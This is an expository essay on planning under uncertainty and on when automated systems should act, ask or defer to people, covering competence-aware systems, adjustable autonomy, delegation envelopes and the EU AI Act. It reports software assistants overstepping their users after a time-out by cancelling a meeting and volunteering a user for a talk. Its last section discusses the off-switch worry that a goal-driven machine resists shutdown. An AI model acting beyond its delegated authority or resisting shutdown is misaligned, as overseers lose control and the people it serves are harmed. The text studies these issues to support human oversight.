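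This conclusion is weaker than the one about limited plans. The number of situations suggests that nobody could find an optimal universal plan, but leaves open whether one exists. An earlier workshop paper, *Locally Global Planning* (Pollock, 2000), questioned its existence too. A machine has some chance of still running at any future date, so there is no natural point at which to stop counting gains and losses, and late ones could decide between two policies. Discounting keeps the total finite if the gain or loss at each step is bounded, but somebody has to choose the discount factor, and a different factor can favour a different policy.

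### Three hundred slippery blocks

Pollock also wanted to show that planners fail on problems people find easy. He imagines a table with 300 numbered blocks and a panel with a button for each. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and every block removed earns $100. Each block has a 0.5 probability of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but removes a greasy one only one time in ten. On each of 300 turns, the player can press a button or do nothing, and between turns can pay $1 to see which blocks remain.

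According to Pollock, everyone he asked quickly found the best plan: press each button once and never look. A first press succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it earns $55 on average and costs $2, for a net value of $53. Three hundred first presses are worth 300 × $53 = $15,900. A block that stays on the table after a press must be greasy, so pressing its button again is worth only $10 − $2 = $8 and uses a turn that could have gone to a new block. No press can be worth more than $53 and there are at most 300 presses, so no plan can do better.

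If the same problem is treated as a partially observable MDP, the blocks can be in $2^{600}$ states, about $10^{180}$, because each may be on or off the table and clean or greasy. The player could reach more than $10^{744}$ belief states. Pollock, in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, adds that there are about $10^{614}$ equally good orders in which to press the buttons, so a planner that compares them all will never finish. He concludes that no existing planner could solve the problem, but concedes that two of them, B-PRODIGY and Mahinur, might well return the right plan without establishing that it is optimal.

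The example doesn't support his claim that open problems have no optimal plans, because it is a closed problem with a best plan that a short proof identifies. It does count against search methods that map every situation before choosing what to do.

Even there, Pollock was too quick to reject splitting the problem into 300 single-block problems. He rejected it because the best policy for one block alone is to press, look, and press again if the block is still there, which ignores the shortage of turns. If the planner adds a $20 charge per press to account for the shortage, a first press is still worth $33, but a second press on a greasy block loses $12. The best policy for each block is then to press once and not look, which uses exactly 300 turns for the 300 blocks. The mathematician Peter Whittle had used this kind of charge in 1988 to divide up problems in which many projects compete for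 limited attention.

Later planners also weaken the argument from size. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, samples possible states and simulates what might follow, so it never has to list every state. They ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states. Such a planner needs only a simulator, and a programmer could write one for the slippery blocks in a few lines, so the problem is not hard to encode. But Silver and Veness did not test POMCP on the blocks, and a search with 301 choices at each of 300 turns might still miss the best plan, or find it without proving it optimal.

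### Locally global planning

Pollock bases his replacement on how he thinks people solve the blocks problem. They make a small plan for one block, repeat it for the others, and check whether the small plans interfere with each other. He calls the general version of this method locally global planning.

The machine keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. This is far smaller than a universal plan. Thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan with 300 instructions, and it is silent about any situation that none of the thirty covers. When the machine thinks of a change $C$ to its master plan $M$, it computes the change's marginal expected value:

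$$\mathrm{MEV}(C,M)=\mathrm{EV}(M\Delta C)-\mathrm{EV}(M)$$

Here $M\Delta C$ is the master plan after the change. Under Pollock's rule, the change is rational if and only if this number is positive. The machine starts with an empty master plan, makes any change that improves it, and keeps searching for more. When it has to act, it uses the best master plan it has found so far.

A change may delete some plans and add others. If a robot truck finds cheaper fuel, it has to drop its earlier refuelling plan when it adopts the new one, since it can fill its tank only once. In the gold and silver case, suppose the master plan contains the overloaded trip, worth 110. Replacing it with the gold trip alone lowers the total by 20, and replacing it with the silver trip alone lowers it by 60, but replacing it with both trips raises the total by 30. A planner that considered only one-for-one swaps would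 never replace the overloaded trip.

In the flood, the rule counts the later work the relief team would lose if its only vehicle went into the river. Suppose the team has already adopted plans for later trips, on which that vehicle would treat another 400 patients on average. A 10% chance of losing it reduces that average by 40, so the marginal value of crossing the bridge is 90 − 40 = 50, and the detour, at 59, is better. The detour is better whenever the later work exceeds 310 patients, the same threshold as for $k$, the worth of a vehicle in patients. The dispatcher can therefore get at least part of $k$ from the team's other plans instead of having to name the whole number.

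Recalculating the value of the whole master plan for each change would take too long, so Pollock's machine assumes by default that a new plan adds its own value to the total, unless it finds evidence against this. One plan might drain a battery that another needs, move a truck to the wrong side of town, or make a goal less valuable, as when eating a dill pickle makes a dish of ice cream less enjoyable. Plans can also help each other by sharing a step. When the machine finds an interaction, it tries to repair the plans involved and leaves the rest alone.

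The approach therefore depends on finding the interactions that matter. A planner that overlooked the threat to the later trips would add 90 and 400 and send the vehicle over the bridge. Pollock only tentatively sketched how a program might search for interactions, and admitted that nobody yet knew whether it could do so efficiently. He had not built the planner when he published the argument, so he had no results to compare with those of the planners he criticised.

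*Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (2001) also judges new plans against old ones. It builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that existing intentions frame the later reasoning of anyone with limited time and computing power.

### Comparing like with like

The series of ever better plans for the office robot depends on comparing plans of different scope. "Office 2, then recharge" beats "office 1" only because it includes a task that the other plan leaves out. If the robot can recharge equally well after either delivery, a fair comparison includes recharging in both plans. Office 1 then wins 15 to 13, as it won 10 to 8 without recharging, so the planner can identify the better delivery without planning everything the robot will do afterward.

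This answers Pollock's claim that no limited plan can be optimal, and it does not need the ban on joining errands that he rejected. The overloaded trip and the two separate trips do the same job, so they have the same scope, and the two trips are better. The comparison is also close to his own rule that the better of two additions is the one that adds more to the master plan. A planner that picks the best addition from a list is optimising over that list.

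A drawback of this answer is that the best plan can depend on what the planner holds fixed. Taking the bridge is best if the vehicle has no later work, but the detour is better if 400 patients are waiting for it. Those later trips may also be badly planned, and then the detour is only the best way to protect a poor schedule.

Savage faced the same difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Taken literally, his theory requires a person to choose one policy for her whole life, which he thought nobody could do. In practice, people isolate a decision in what he called a small world, a simplified description that ignores most distinctions. The flood table describes one. An optimal plan exists inside it, but Savage admitted that he had no exact criteria for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience. He accepts Pollock's point about the open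 world and limits optimality to models whose boundaries somebody has chosen. The team can test the boundary of its model by enlarging it. If adding next week's trips changes the best route, the original model left out too much.

Pollock's argument about added errands leaves room for nearly optimal plans, even where no plan has the highest value. If there is a limit to how much value any plan could produce, then for any chosen margin, some plan comes within that margin of the least upper bound on value. However, working out how close a given plan comes may be as hard as finding the best one.

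### Good enough, or the best program?

In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people with limited time set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it, instead of searching for the best one. He later called this satisficing. It doesn't require an optimal plan, so anyone who adopts it concedes Pollock's point.

Pollock rejects satisficing, in which a planner accepts the first plan that reaches a set aspiration level. In the blocks problem, a planner with a level of $15,000 could stop after pressing 284 buttons, which is worth $15,052, and leave 16 profitable presses unused. With a level of $16,000, it would search for ever because no plan is worth that much. Pollock concludes that a planner has to know the best plan before it can set the level sensibly. That conclusion is too strong, because Simon allowed aspirations to rise when good options are easy to find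 and fall when they are scarce. Pollock's own rule provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces it when a better one is found.

Neither rule specifies how long to keep searching. In the flood, nobody treats patients during the hours spent at the computer. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that people should maximise expected utility after subtracting what is lost by deliberating. But working out how long to think also takes time, and can be harder than the original decision.

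Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid this regress by changing what the designer optimises. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long. They look for the best program instead of the best action or plan:

$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M} V(l,M,E)$$

Here $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is how well program $l$ does on that machine in environment $E$, including the effects of slow computation. They call the program with the highest $V$ bounded-optimal.

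Suppose the relief agency compares three programs over many floods, and each hour of delay costs 6 patients:

| Program | Patients treated if planning took no time | Planning time | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 80 | none | 80 |
| Short search | 85 | 20 minutes | 83 |
| Exhaustive search | 88 | 2 hours | 76 |

The short search is the best of the three, even though it often picks a route that the exhaustive search would improve.

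Adding an errand to a plan makes a new plan, but a program already determines what the machine will do in every situation it meets. Every program is in this sense a compact universal plan, so a machine can store one despite the $10^{90}$ situations. Since a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one must be the best for a given environment and measure of success. Russell and Subramanian thus defend optimality against Pollock's argument, but they concede that the plans a good program produces need not be optimal.

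Russell and Subramanian show how to construct the best program for a simple class of machine designs, and illustrate this with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. They also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. In both cases the designer has to describe the environment first. The designer of a rover for an unknown planet, for example, has to decide which planets are likely, and so closes the problem before the rover starts to plan.

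Locally global planning is one candidate for the best program, but nobody has shown that it is the best. The philosopher Adam Morton raised this objection in his review of Pollock's book *Thinking about Acting* (2006). Pollock's agents calculate carefully about small plans but keep a loose long-term plan for as long as it works well enough, which Morton compares to satisficing. He asks why this division of effort should be better than others, since a procedure made of efficient parts need not be efficient as a whole. He also points out that people make mistakes, and may find a routine that saves computation harder to follow correctly.

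### Planners that keep revising

Because nobody can prepare for every situation, many planners look a limited distance ahead, carry out a step or two, observe the result and plan again. If they optimise at all, they do so only within that horizon, so its length can change the plan. A planner sends the relief vehicle over the bridge if its horizon covers only today's delivery, but chooses the detour if the horizon includes the later trips.

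Replanning also doesn't remove the need to take probabilities into account. FF-Replan, by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004. It planned as if every action would have its most likely outcome, and made a new plan whenever something else happened. In the flood, it would treat the bridge as sound and replan after losing the vehicle. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux argued in 2007 that many competition problems penalised such mistakes too little.

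Pollock's call to improve plans gradually departed less from existing work than he suggested. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, had studied how to modify a plan when the task or the expected state of the world changes. Knoblock (2005), in *Plan Optimization by Plan Rewriting*, describes a planner that produces a plan early and then improves it with rewriting rules for as long as time allows. But those methods mostly improve the solution to one stated problem, while Pollock wanted a machine to manage all its plans together for as long as it runs.

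In *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation*, Siddiqui and Haslum (2015) found that planners of this kind tend to improve their plans quickly and then stall, with the plans still very far from the best possible even after several hours. They responded by taking a finished plan apart and improving sections of it separately, much as Pollock had recommended for the master plan. They could tell that the planners had stalled because the test problems were closed, with fixed goals and a fixed set of actions, so they could calculate a limit on how good a plan could be. The operators of a rover on an unknown planet would have no such limit to compare its plans with.

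## How does the right to decide change which plan is best?

Suppose the relief organisation adds a rule that requires the dispatcher's approval for any plan that puts a vehicle at risk. The rule covers the bridge (A), the split load (C) and the light vehicle (E), so the planner can order only the detour (B) on its own. If the dispatcher doesn't answer her radio, the vehicle must take the detour. The team then treats 59 patients on average instead of 90, but avoids the 10% risk of losing the vehicle. The rule changes the best plan the machine may carry out, even though the river and the team's values are the same.

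### A limit, a cost or a choice

A modeller can build authority into a planning model as a limit on which plans are permitted. The planner then looks for the best permitted plan and ignores the rest, whatever they would achieve. The vehicle would still take the detour if ten times as many patients were waiting on either route, even though the loss from the dispatcher's silence would rise from 31 patients to 310.

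A modeller can also represent authority by subtracting from a plan's score. The most obvious thing to subtract is the value of the person's time. If consulting the dispatcher keeps her from other work worth 3 patients, crossing with her approval scores 87 and crossing without it scores 90. A planner that represents authority only in this way will leave her out unless her answers improve its plans by more than 3 patients. The modeller could instead subtract a penalty for acting without approval. With a penalty of 40 patients, the unapproved crossing scores 50 and the planner takes the detour. But if twice as many patients were waiting, crossing would beat the detour by 62 before the penalty, and the planner would cross without approval.

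The third method is to let the plan choose how much to involve a person at each step. The vehicle might drive the dry highway on its own, ask before entering the water, and let the driver take over on the bridge. A model can combine all three methods by limiting which arrangements are allowed, using costs to compare the rest, and having the plan pick one for each step.

### Competence-aware systems

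*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that chooses each action together with a level of autonomy, such as "open the door after approval" or "open the door unsupervised". It builds on a stochastic shortest path problem, in which the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The state includes the autonomy level used in the previous step, because a person who is already watching may react differently from one who has to be called over. Including it also lets the designer penalize switching levels too often.

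An autonomy profile $\kappa$ lists the autonomy levels allowed for each action in each state, and the planner may consider only policies that respect it. The planner also uses a feedback model to predict how the person will respond. This model learns the probabilities $\lambda$ of approval, refusal, override or no response, and the probabilities $\tau$ of where the person will take the machine if she takes over.

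These predictions enter the rule for what happens next. With $T$ for the machine's own transition probabilities, the chance of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ is

$$\bar T(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\tau(s'\mid s,a) & \text{no autonomy}\\[2pt] \lambda_{\text{yes}}\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\lambda_{\text{no}}\,[s'=s] & \text{verified}\\[2pt] \lambda_{\text{none}}\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\lambda_{\text{override}}\,\tau(s'\mid s,a) & \text{supervised}\\[2pt] T(s'\mid s,a) & \text{unsupervised}\end{cases}$$

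where $[s'=s]$ is 1 if the machine stays where it is and 0 otherwise. Take the office robot, which reaches the next room on 90% of its attempts. Suppose a person who moves it always succeeds, approves 80% of its requests, and overrides 10% of the attempts she supervises:

| Level | Person's part | Chance of reaching the next room |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | moves the robot herself | 100% |
| Verified | must approve first | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |
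| Supervised | watches and may take over | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 91% |
| Unsupervised | none | 90% |

After a person refuses, the robot is still in the same room, and the state doesn't record her answer. The model therefore predicts about the same chance of approval if the robot asks again, although a real person would probably refuse again. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a later driving simulation in which the car had to pick a different action after a refusal.

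The cost of a step combines the ordinary cost of the action, the cost of operating at the chosen level (such as the wait for a free remote operator), and the human cost, which is the burden on the person. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. In the driving simulation, the human cost was 10 for driving manually, 2 for considering a request, 1 for supervising and 0 for unsupervised driving. A refusal added 3 and an override added 10. If the person objects to a share $q$ of the car's actions, the average human cost is $2+3q$ for a request and $1+10q$ for supervision. Asking first therefore has a lower average human cost than supervision when the person objects to more than one action in seven, ignoring what the car has to do after a refusal.

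Basich and colleagues define a robot's competence as the best level of autonomy for it, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds. This is often the highest level the person allows, but constant overrides can make a high level worse than a lower one. Competence therefore depends on the person as well as the robot, and a capable robot has low competence if the person underrates it and keeps stopping it.

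The initial profile may be too cautious, so the system can try a neighbouring level that the profile forbids if that level looks better and the person gives permission first. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration, and they prove in the later version that a system which starts within the levels the person would allow stays within them. But they count a level as allowed if there is any chance she would approve it, so the proof rules out only levels she would never approve and does not protect against careless approval.

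### What the experiments found

The first test used a simulated delivery robot on a campus with road crossings and doors. A door's colour showed whether the robot was allowed to open it, but the meaning of the colours varied by building, and the robot had to learn it from feedback. At first, the robot could only ask for approval or hand over to a person when it reached an obstacle. On its first run of a fixed delivery, 45.8% of its actions were requests for approval. By run 150 it had stopped asking, and it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and handed over the other 12.5%.

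After about 275 feedback signals, the robot used the most efficient level in almost all the states it could reach. When each run was a new random delivery, it needed about 450 runs and 375 signals to do so in close to 100% of states across the whole campus.

In the second test, a simulated car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It needed approval to enter that lane. Once it was there, it could not safely stop to wait for an answer, so the model relied on the driver to override the car. After fewer than 60 signals, the car used the most efficient level in nearly 90% of states, and it eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision.

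These percentages measure how well the systems learned to predict a simulated person, not how safely they drove. In a third simulation, on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, Basich and colleagues varied how consistently the simulated person gave the right signal. The system learned the optimal levels in every reachable state for all the simulated people, but a person who was right only 80% of the time had to give roughly twice as many signals as the more consistent ones.

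The Amherst car also changed its routes as it learned where it would need help. It began to avoid the town centre and the university, which had many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. The best route now depended on where the car could drive without involving its passenger.

Real drivers were harder to predict. In override data from two safety drivers of a prototype car, most features in the car's model correlated only weakly with the overrides, and the strongest correlation was about 0.55 in size. The patterns also differed between the two drivers. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) treat feedback that looks random as a sign that the model is missing a feature. If a robot gets permission to open doors only half the time, it searches its unused sensor data for a feature that separates the approvals from the refusals. It might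 find that the person approves all the light doors and refuses all the heavy ones.

The missing feature may be unrelated to safety. A passenger who is embarrassed by the drivers queuing behind her may take over from a car that is waiting sensibly. A car that learns to predict this will treat waiting there as something it cannot do alone.

### If the human were not always the authority

Basich and colleagues assume that the human always has sole authority, so the profile limits only what the machine may do. A person's override always takes effect, and only a person can allow the machine to use a new level of autonomy.

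Without the assumption, the model would need a second profile that limits the person's actions, and a rule for conflicts. Suppose the dispatcher orders the vehicle over the bridge and a sensor then reports that the middle section is gone. If the software may refuse, the vehicle might not cross when ordered to, and the planner has to predict when a refusal would be justified. The guarantee about new levels would also be meaningless if the machine could grant itself permission.

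Basich and colleagues' examples come close to such a case, because one of their ethical limits forbids a car to hand control to a drowsy driver. The car keeps control because the person is unfit to take it, although people set the limit. They also assume a single human authority, so their model has no rule for what happens if the dispatcher approves the crossing and the driver refuses.

### Planning for silence

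A competence-aware system predicts what a person will answer but doesn't model the process of reaching her. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which first appeared in 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) focus on the possibility that she never replies. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. An early version learned from examples when to ask its user. If the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

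The designers added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because each delay looked reasonable on its own.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide". A strategy can also include a step, written D, that buys time by changing arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by postponing the meeting. For a strategy that waits until time $t^*$, the expected utility is

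$$EU=\int_0^{t^*}p(t)\,[Q_H-W(t)]\,dt+\Pr(\text{no reply by }t^*)\,[Q_A-W(t^*)]$$

Here $p(t)$ describes when the person is likely to reply, $Q_H$ is the quality of her decision, $Q_A$ is the quality of the agent's decision, and $W(t)$ is the loss from waiting.

In the flood, suppose the dispatcher would approve the bridge and takes 20 minutes to reply on average. However long the team has already waited, the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same. Each hour of delay means 6 fewer patients treated. If the planner switches to the detour after 20 minutes without a reply, the team treats about 77 patients on average, compared with 88 if the planner waits for the reply however long it takes. The prospects from waiting longer never change, so there is never a good moment to stop. Scerri and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm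 from waiting doesn't accelerate.

The result changes if the dispatcher's radio may be broken. Each minute without a reply is further evidence of a fault, and if the chance of one was 10% at the start, the planner should stop waiting after about 97 minutes. The best time-out depends on whether and how soon the person is likely to reply, and on how much harm the delay does. Users of the assistants took about five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide about giving a presentation.

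A change to the plan may also give the person more time to decide, with little loss. If both roads to the clinic share their first half-hour, the vehicle can leave at once and the dispatcher has until the fork to answer. In their experiments, Scerri and colleagues found that agents made more decisions themselves when the penalty for such changes was very low or very high than when it was moderate.

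The group computed its strategies with MDPs that had 2,800 states for each meeting. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the postponements without asking. The assistants also picked the speaker in five of seven cases. Scerri and colleagues report that the new method consistently made sensible decisions, but the users included the designers, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with the old method in daily use.

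Users also wanted firm limits. Some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime, or to act without asking in the last minutes before a meeting. A limit like this can affect much earlier choices. If the road to the bridge is too narrow to turn around on and only the dispatcher may approve the crossing, the planner cannot send the vehicle down that road without her approval, because it might get stuck with no permitted action.

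### Permission given in advance

An organisation can avoid many of these delays by approving some kinds of action in advance. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an AI agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows an approved procedure and falls within the agent's authority. The agent has to ask about actions at the edge of the envelope. For actions outside it, the agent must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing.

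In one example, a business traveller's meeting has moved. The agent may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. It needs approval for an international flight or a larger fare increase.

An agent often can't be sure that an action meets the conditions, since it has to interpret instructions in ordinary language. Armesto and Kolb therefore propose that the required confidence should rise with the severity of the action:

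$$\Pr(\text{all four conditions hold})\ \ge\ \alpha\bigl(R(a)\bigr)$$

where $R(a)$ is the severity of action $a$ and $\alpha$ never falls as severity rises. Suppose the dispatcher left an order to "use the fastest road", and the planner is 95% confident that she meant to include the bridge. That could be enough to load the vehicle, for which the team requires 80%, but not to cross, for which it requires 99%. The 95% concerns her permission and says nothing about whether the bridge will hold.

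The threshold depends on how severe the action is, not on how much good it might do. More patients at the clinic would not lower it, so it works as a limit rather than a penalty that enough benefit could outweigh. It still allows some unauthorised actions, since a 99% requirement permits an error in up to one case in a hundred.

Permission to take each step may not extend to the whole sequence. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. An agent that checks each step separately would miss this restriction. Armesto and Kolb propose the envelope as a concept and suggest tests for it, but have not yet shown that it makes deployed agents safer or faster.

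### Where hard limits come from

Basich and colleagues sort the limits on a machine's autonomy into four kinds. A legal limit might forbid a car to drive itself near a school, and a technical limit might prevent it from driving itself in snow that blocks its sensors. The rule about drowsy drivers is an ethical limit. Tentative limits apply while people are still learning what the system can do, and gated exploration is meant to relax only these. A planner that treated a legal limit as tentative might ask its user for permission she has no power to give.

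Some official rules are less specific than an autonomy profile. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator.

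A US defence department directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The department can change the directive because it is the department's own policy, but a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

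Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk. These include systems that dispatch emergency medical aid, so the relief team's planner might well be covered in Europe. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and watch for her own tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

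These duties would rule out a planner that nobody can stop, but they don't require the dispatcher to approve each journey. Article 14 comes closest to a fixed approval rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

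### A right or a matter of competence?

Some people hold that the authority to decide is a right, and that better results cannot justify taking it away. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what others may do and are not goals to weigh against other goals. On this view, the planner may not act while the dispatcher is silent, however good its estimate is. The case is strongest for the driver, who could drown. If a planner may send her over the bridge without her consent whenever enough patients are waiting, her right to refuse is only one more factor to weigh against their needs.

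The opposing view is that authority should go to whoever decides best. Robinson (2021) takes this approach to dividing a robot's work in *Variable autonomy assignment algorithms for human-robot interactions*. The first algorithm ranks levels of autonomy by how often the machine's routines succeed at each part of a task, and the second looks for the division of work with the lowest expected cost. Neither criterion gives weight to a person's right to decide. Leaving that right out is sensible for picking objects out of a bin, where people lose nothing important by handing over a step.

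A strict right to decide can leave patients without help. If the dispatcher were unreachable in 20 of 100 floods, the rule would reduce the expected number of patients helped by 620 and save two vehicles. But competence is harder to measure than the second view suggests. In a competence-aware system, it depends partly on what the person approves, so it can't independently show that the machine should have her authority. Success rates avoid this circularity, but someone has to define success first. A planner may predict floods better than the dispatcher without having the right to decide how to weigh patients against vehicles.

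In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority is normally justified when people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. He made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Agreeing to risk one's life seems to fall under this exception, while the choice of the quicker of two safe roads seems better left to whoever is more competent to make it.

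The relief team can recover much of the 31-patient shortfall without overriding anyone, because the holder of a right can delegate it. The dispatcher, who values a vehicle at 100 patients, could leave a standing order to cross the bridge if she can't be reached and the chance that it is sound is above 0.79. She can use the planner's record at estimating that chance to decide whether to sign the order. The driver, who values the vehicle at 500 patients, would set the threshold at 0.93. With the chance at 0.9, the dispatcher's order would send the vehicle over the bridge and the driver's would send it by another road. Making the planner more accurate would not settle whose order the team should follow.

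## When should the machine act, ask or hand over?

A standing order covers the floods in which nobody can reach the dispatcher. Suppose this time she is at her post and can inspect the bridge before the vehicle leaves, but the delay means the team treats three fewer patients elsewhere. The planner can send the vehicle at once, ask her to check the bridge, or hand over the choice of route, which researchers call deferral.

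### What an answer is worth

An answer has value only if it could change the plan. Without one, the planner crosses the bridge and the team treats 90 patients on average. If the dispatcher always judges the bridge correctly, the vehicle crosses when it is sound and takes the detour when it is weak, which gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. Decision theorists call the difference of 5 patients the value of information. It exceeds the 3 patients that the pause costs, so asking scores 92 and beats acting. In general, the planner should ask when

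$$\mathbb E_o\Bigl[\max_{\text{plan}}\ \mathbb E[\text{result}\mid o]\Bigr]-\max_{\text{plan}}\ \mathbb E[\text{result}]\ >\ c$$

where $o$ is the answer and $c$ is the cost of getting it.

Now suppose the dispatcher mistakenly approves 20% of weak bridges and refuses 5% of sound ones. Before subtracting the 3 patients deducted for asking, the average falls to 0.9 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60) + 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 92.2, only 2.2 more than the 90 for crossing without asking. Asking now scores 89.2, so a planner that maximises the average crosses without asking.

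| Choice | Average | Chance of losing the vehicle | Average over the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cross without asking | 90 | 10% | 50 |
| B: take the detour | 59 | 0% | 55 |
| Ask a perfect dispatcher | 92 | 0% | 72 |
| Ask a fallible dispatcher | 89.2 | 2% | 58 |

Asking the dispatcher is better on other criteria, even though she can be wrong. It has the best tail average of the team's three choices and cuts the chance of losing the vehicle from 10% to 2%. A team that values a vehicle at more than 10 patients should therefore ask. The dispatcher, who valued it at 100 patients, and the driver, who valued it at 500, disagreed about whether to cross, but both would rank asking first, with scores of 87.2 and 79.2 respectively.

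Whether asking meets a requirement of at least 50 patients with probability 0.95 depends on which patients count. It does if only the clinic's patients count. If the three patients elsewhere count too, a detour after a refusal scores 47, so asking does not meet the requirement.

The formula assumes that the planner can override her answer, so asking can't lower the expected result unless asking itself causes a loss. Making her answer binding would change nothing at the error rates above, because an approval raises the chance that the bridge is sound to 0.98 and a refusal lowers it to 0.36, and the planner would follow her in both cases. If she refused 15% of sound bridges, however, a refusal would leave the chance at 0.63, and a planner that treated her answer as advice would still send the vehicle across. If her refusal were binding, the vehicle would take the detour and the team would average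 88.6 patients, which is worse than not asking, even before subtracting any loss from asking.

### Thresholds for asking

Whether to ask also depends on how sure the planner is to begin with. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked this out for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each message that its user opened and estimated the probability $p$ that he wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked him, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. The expected utility of each option is a straight line in $p$. For acting, it is

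$$\mathrm{EU}(\text{act})=p\,u(\text{act, wanted})+(1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

The best option at any $p$ is the one whose line is highest there. In the flood example, $p$ is the probability that the bridge is sound, rather than that the user wants help, and the detour replaces doing nothing. Crossing scores $100p$, the detour $50+10p$, and asking a perfect dispatcher $47+50p$. The planner should take the detour when $p$ is below 0.075, ask between 0.075 and 0.94, and cross without asking above 0.94. With the fallible dispatcher, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.88, so the planner no longer asks at 0.9. If pausing to ask reduces the score by more than about 22 patients, asking even a perfect dispatcher is never best, and the planner should cross when $p$ is above the earlier threshold of 5/9 and take the detour below it.

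These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to somebody concentrating on another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability that he wants help before it acts. Somebody in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act at a lower probability. Horvitz found that people wanted to spend longer on a long message before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored a question, the program eventually withdrew it, but it waited longer when it had estimated a higher probability that he wanted help.

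LookOut could also do less when its inferences were uncertain. If it could not identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Users could set the two thresholds themselves without stating any utilities. Horvitz described the design and the timing study, but did not test in a trial whether the thresholds helped people.

### A machine that lets people stop it

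So far the dispatcher has answered questions about the bridge. She also knows how much she values the vehicle, which the machine can't learn by inspecting the river. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that aims to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. The paper responds to a worry in AI safety that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off.

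In their game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person stop it. Let $U$ be the value of the action to her, with 0 for switching off. Acting at once is worth $\mathbb E[U]$ on average. A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action only when it is positive, so waiting for her is worth the average of $\max(U,0)$. That quantity is never below $U$ and never below 0, and so

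$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}$$

Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, so the machine gains by keeping its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as for the value of information.

One planner treats every vehicle value from 0 to 600 patients as equally likely. If it decides alone, it crosses, for an average gain of 1 patient over the detour. If it lets the dispatcher stop the vehicle whenever the value she places on it, $k$, is above 310, the average gain rises to 8. A planner that assigns probability 1 to $k = 300$ predicts that she will allow the crossing, so waiting for her does not raise its expected gain.

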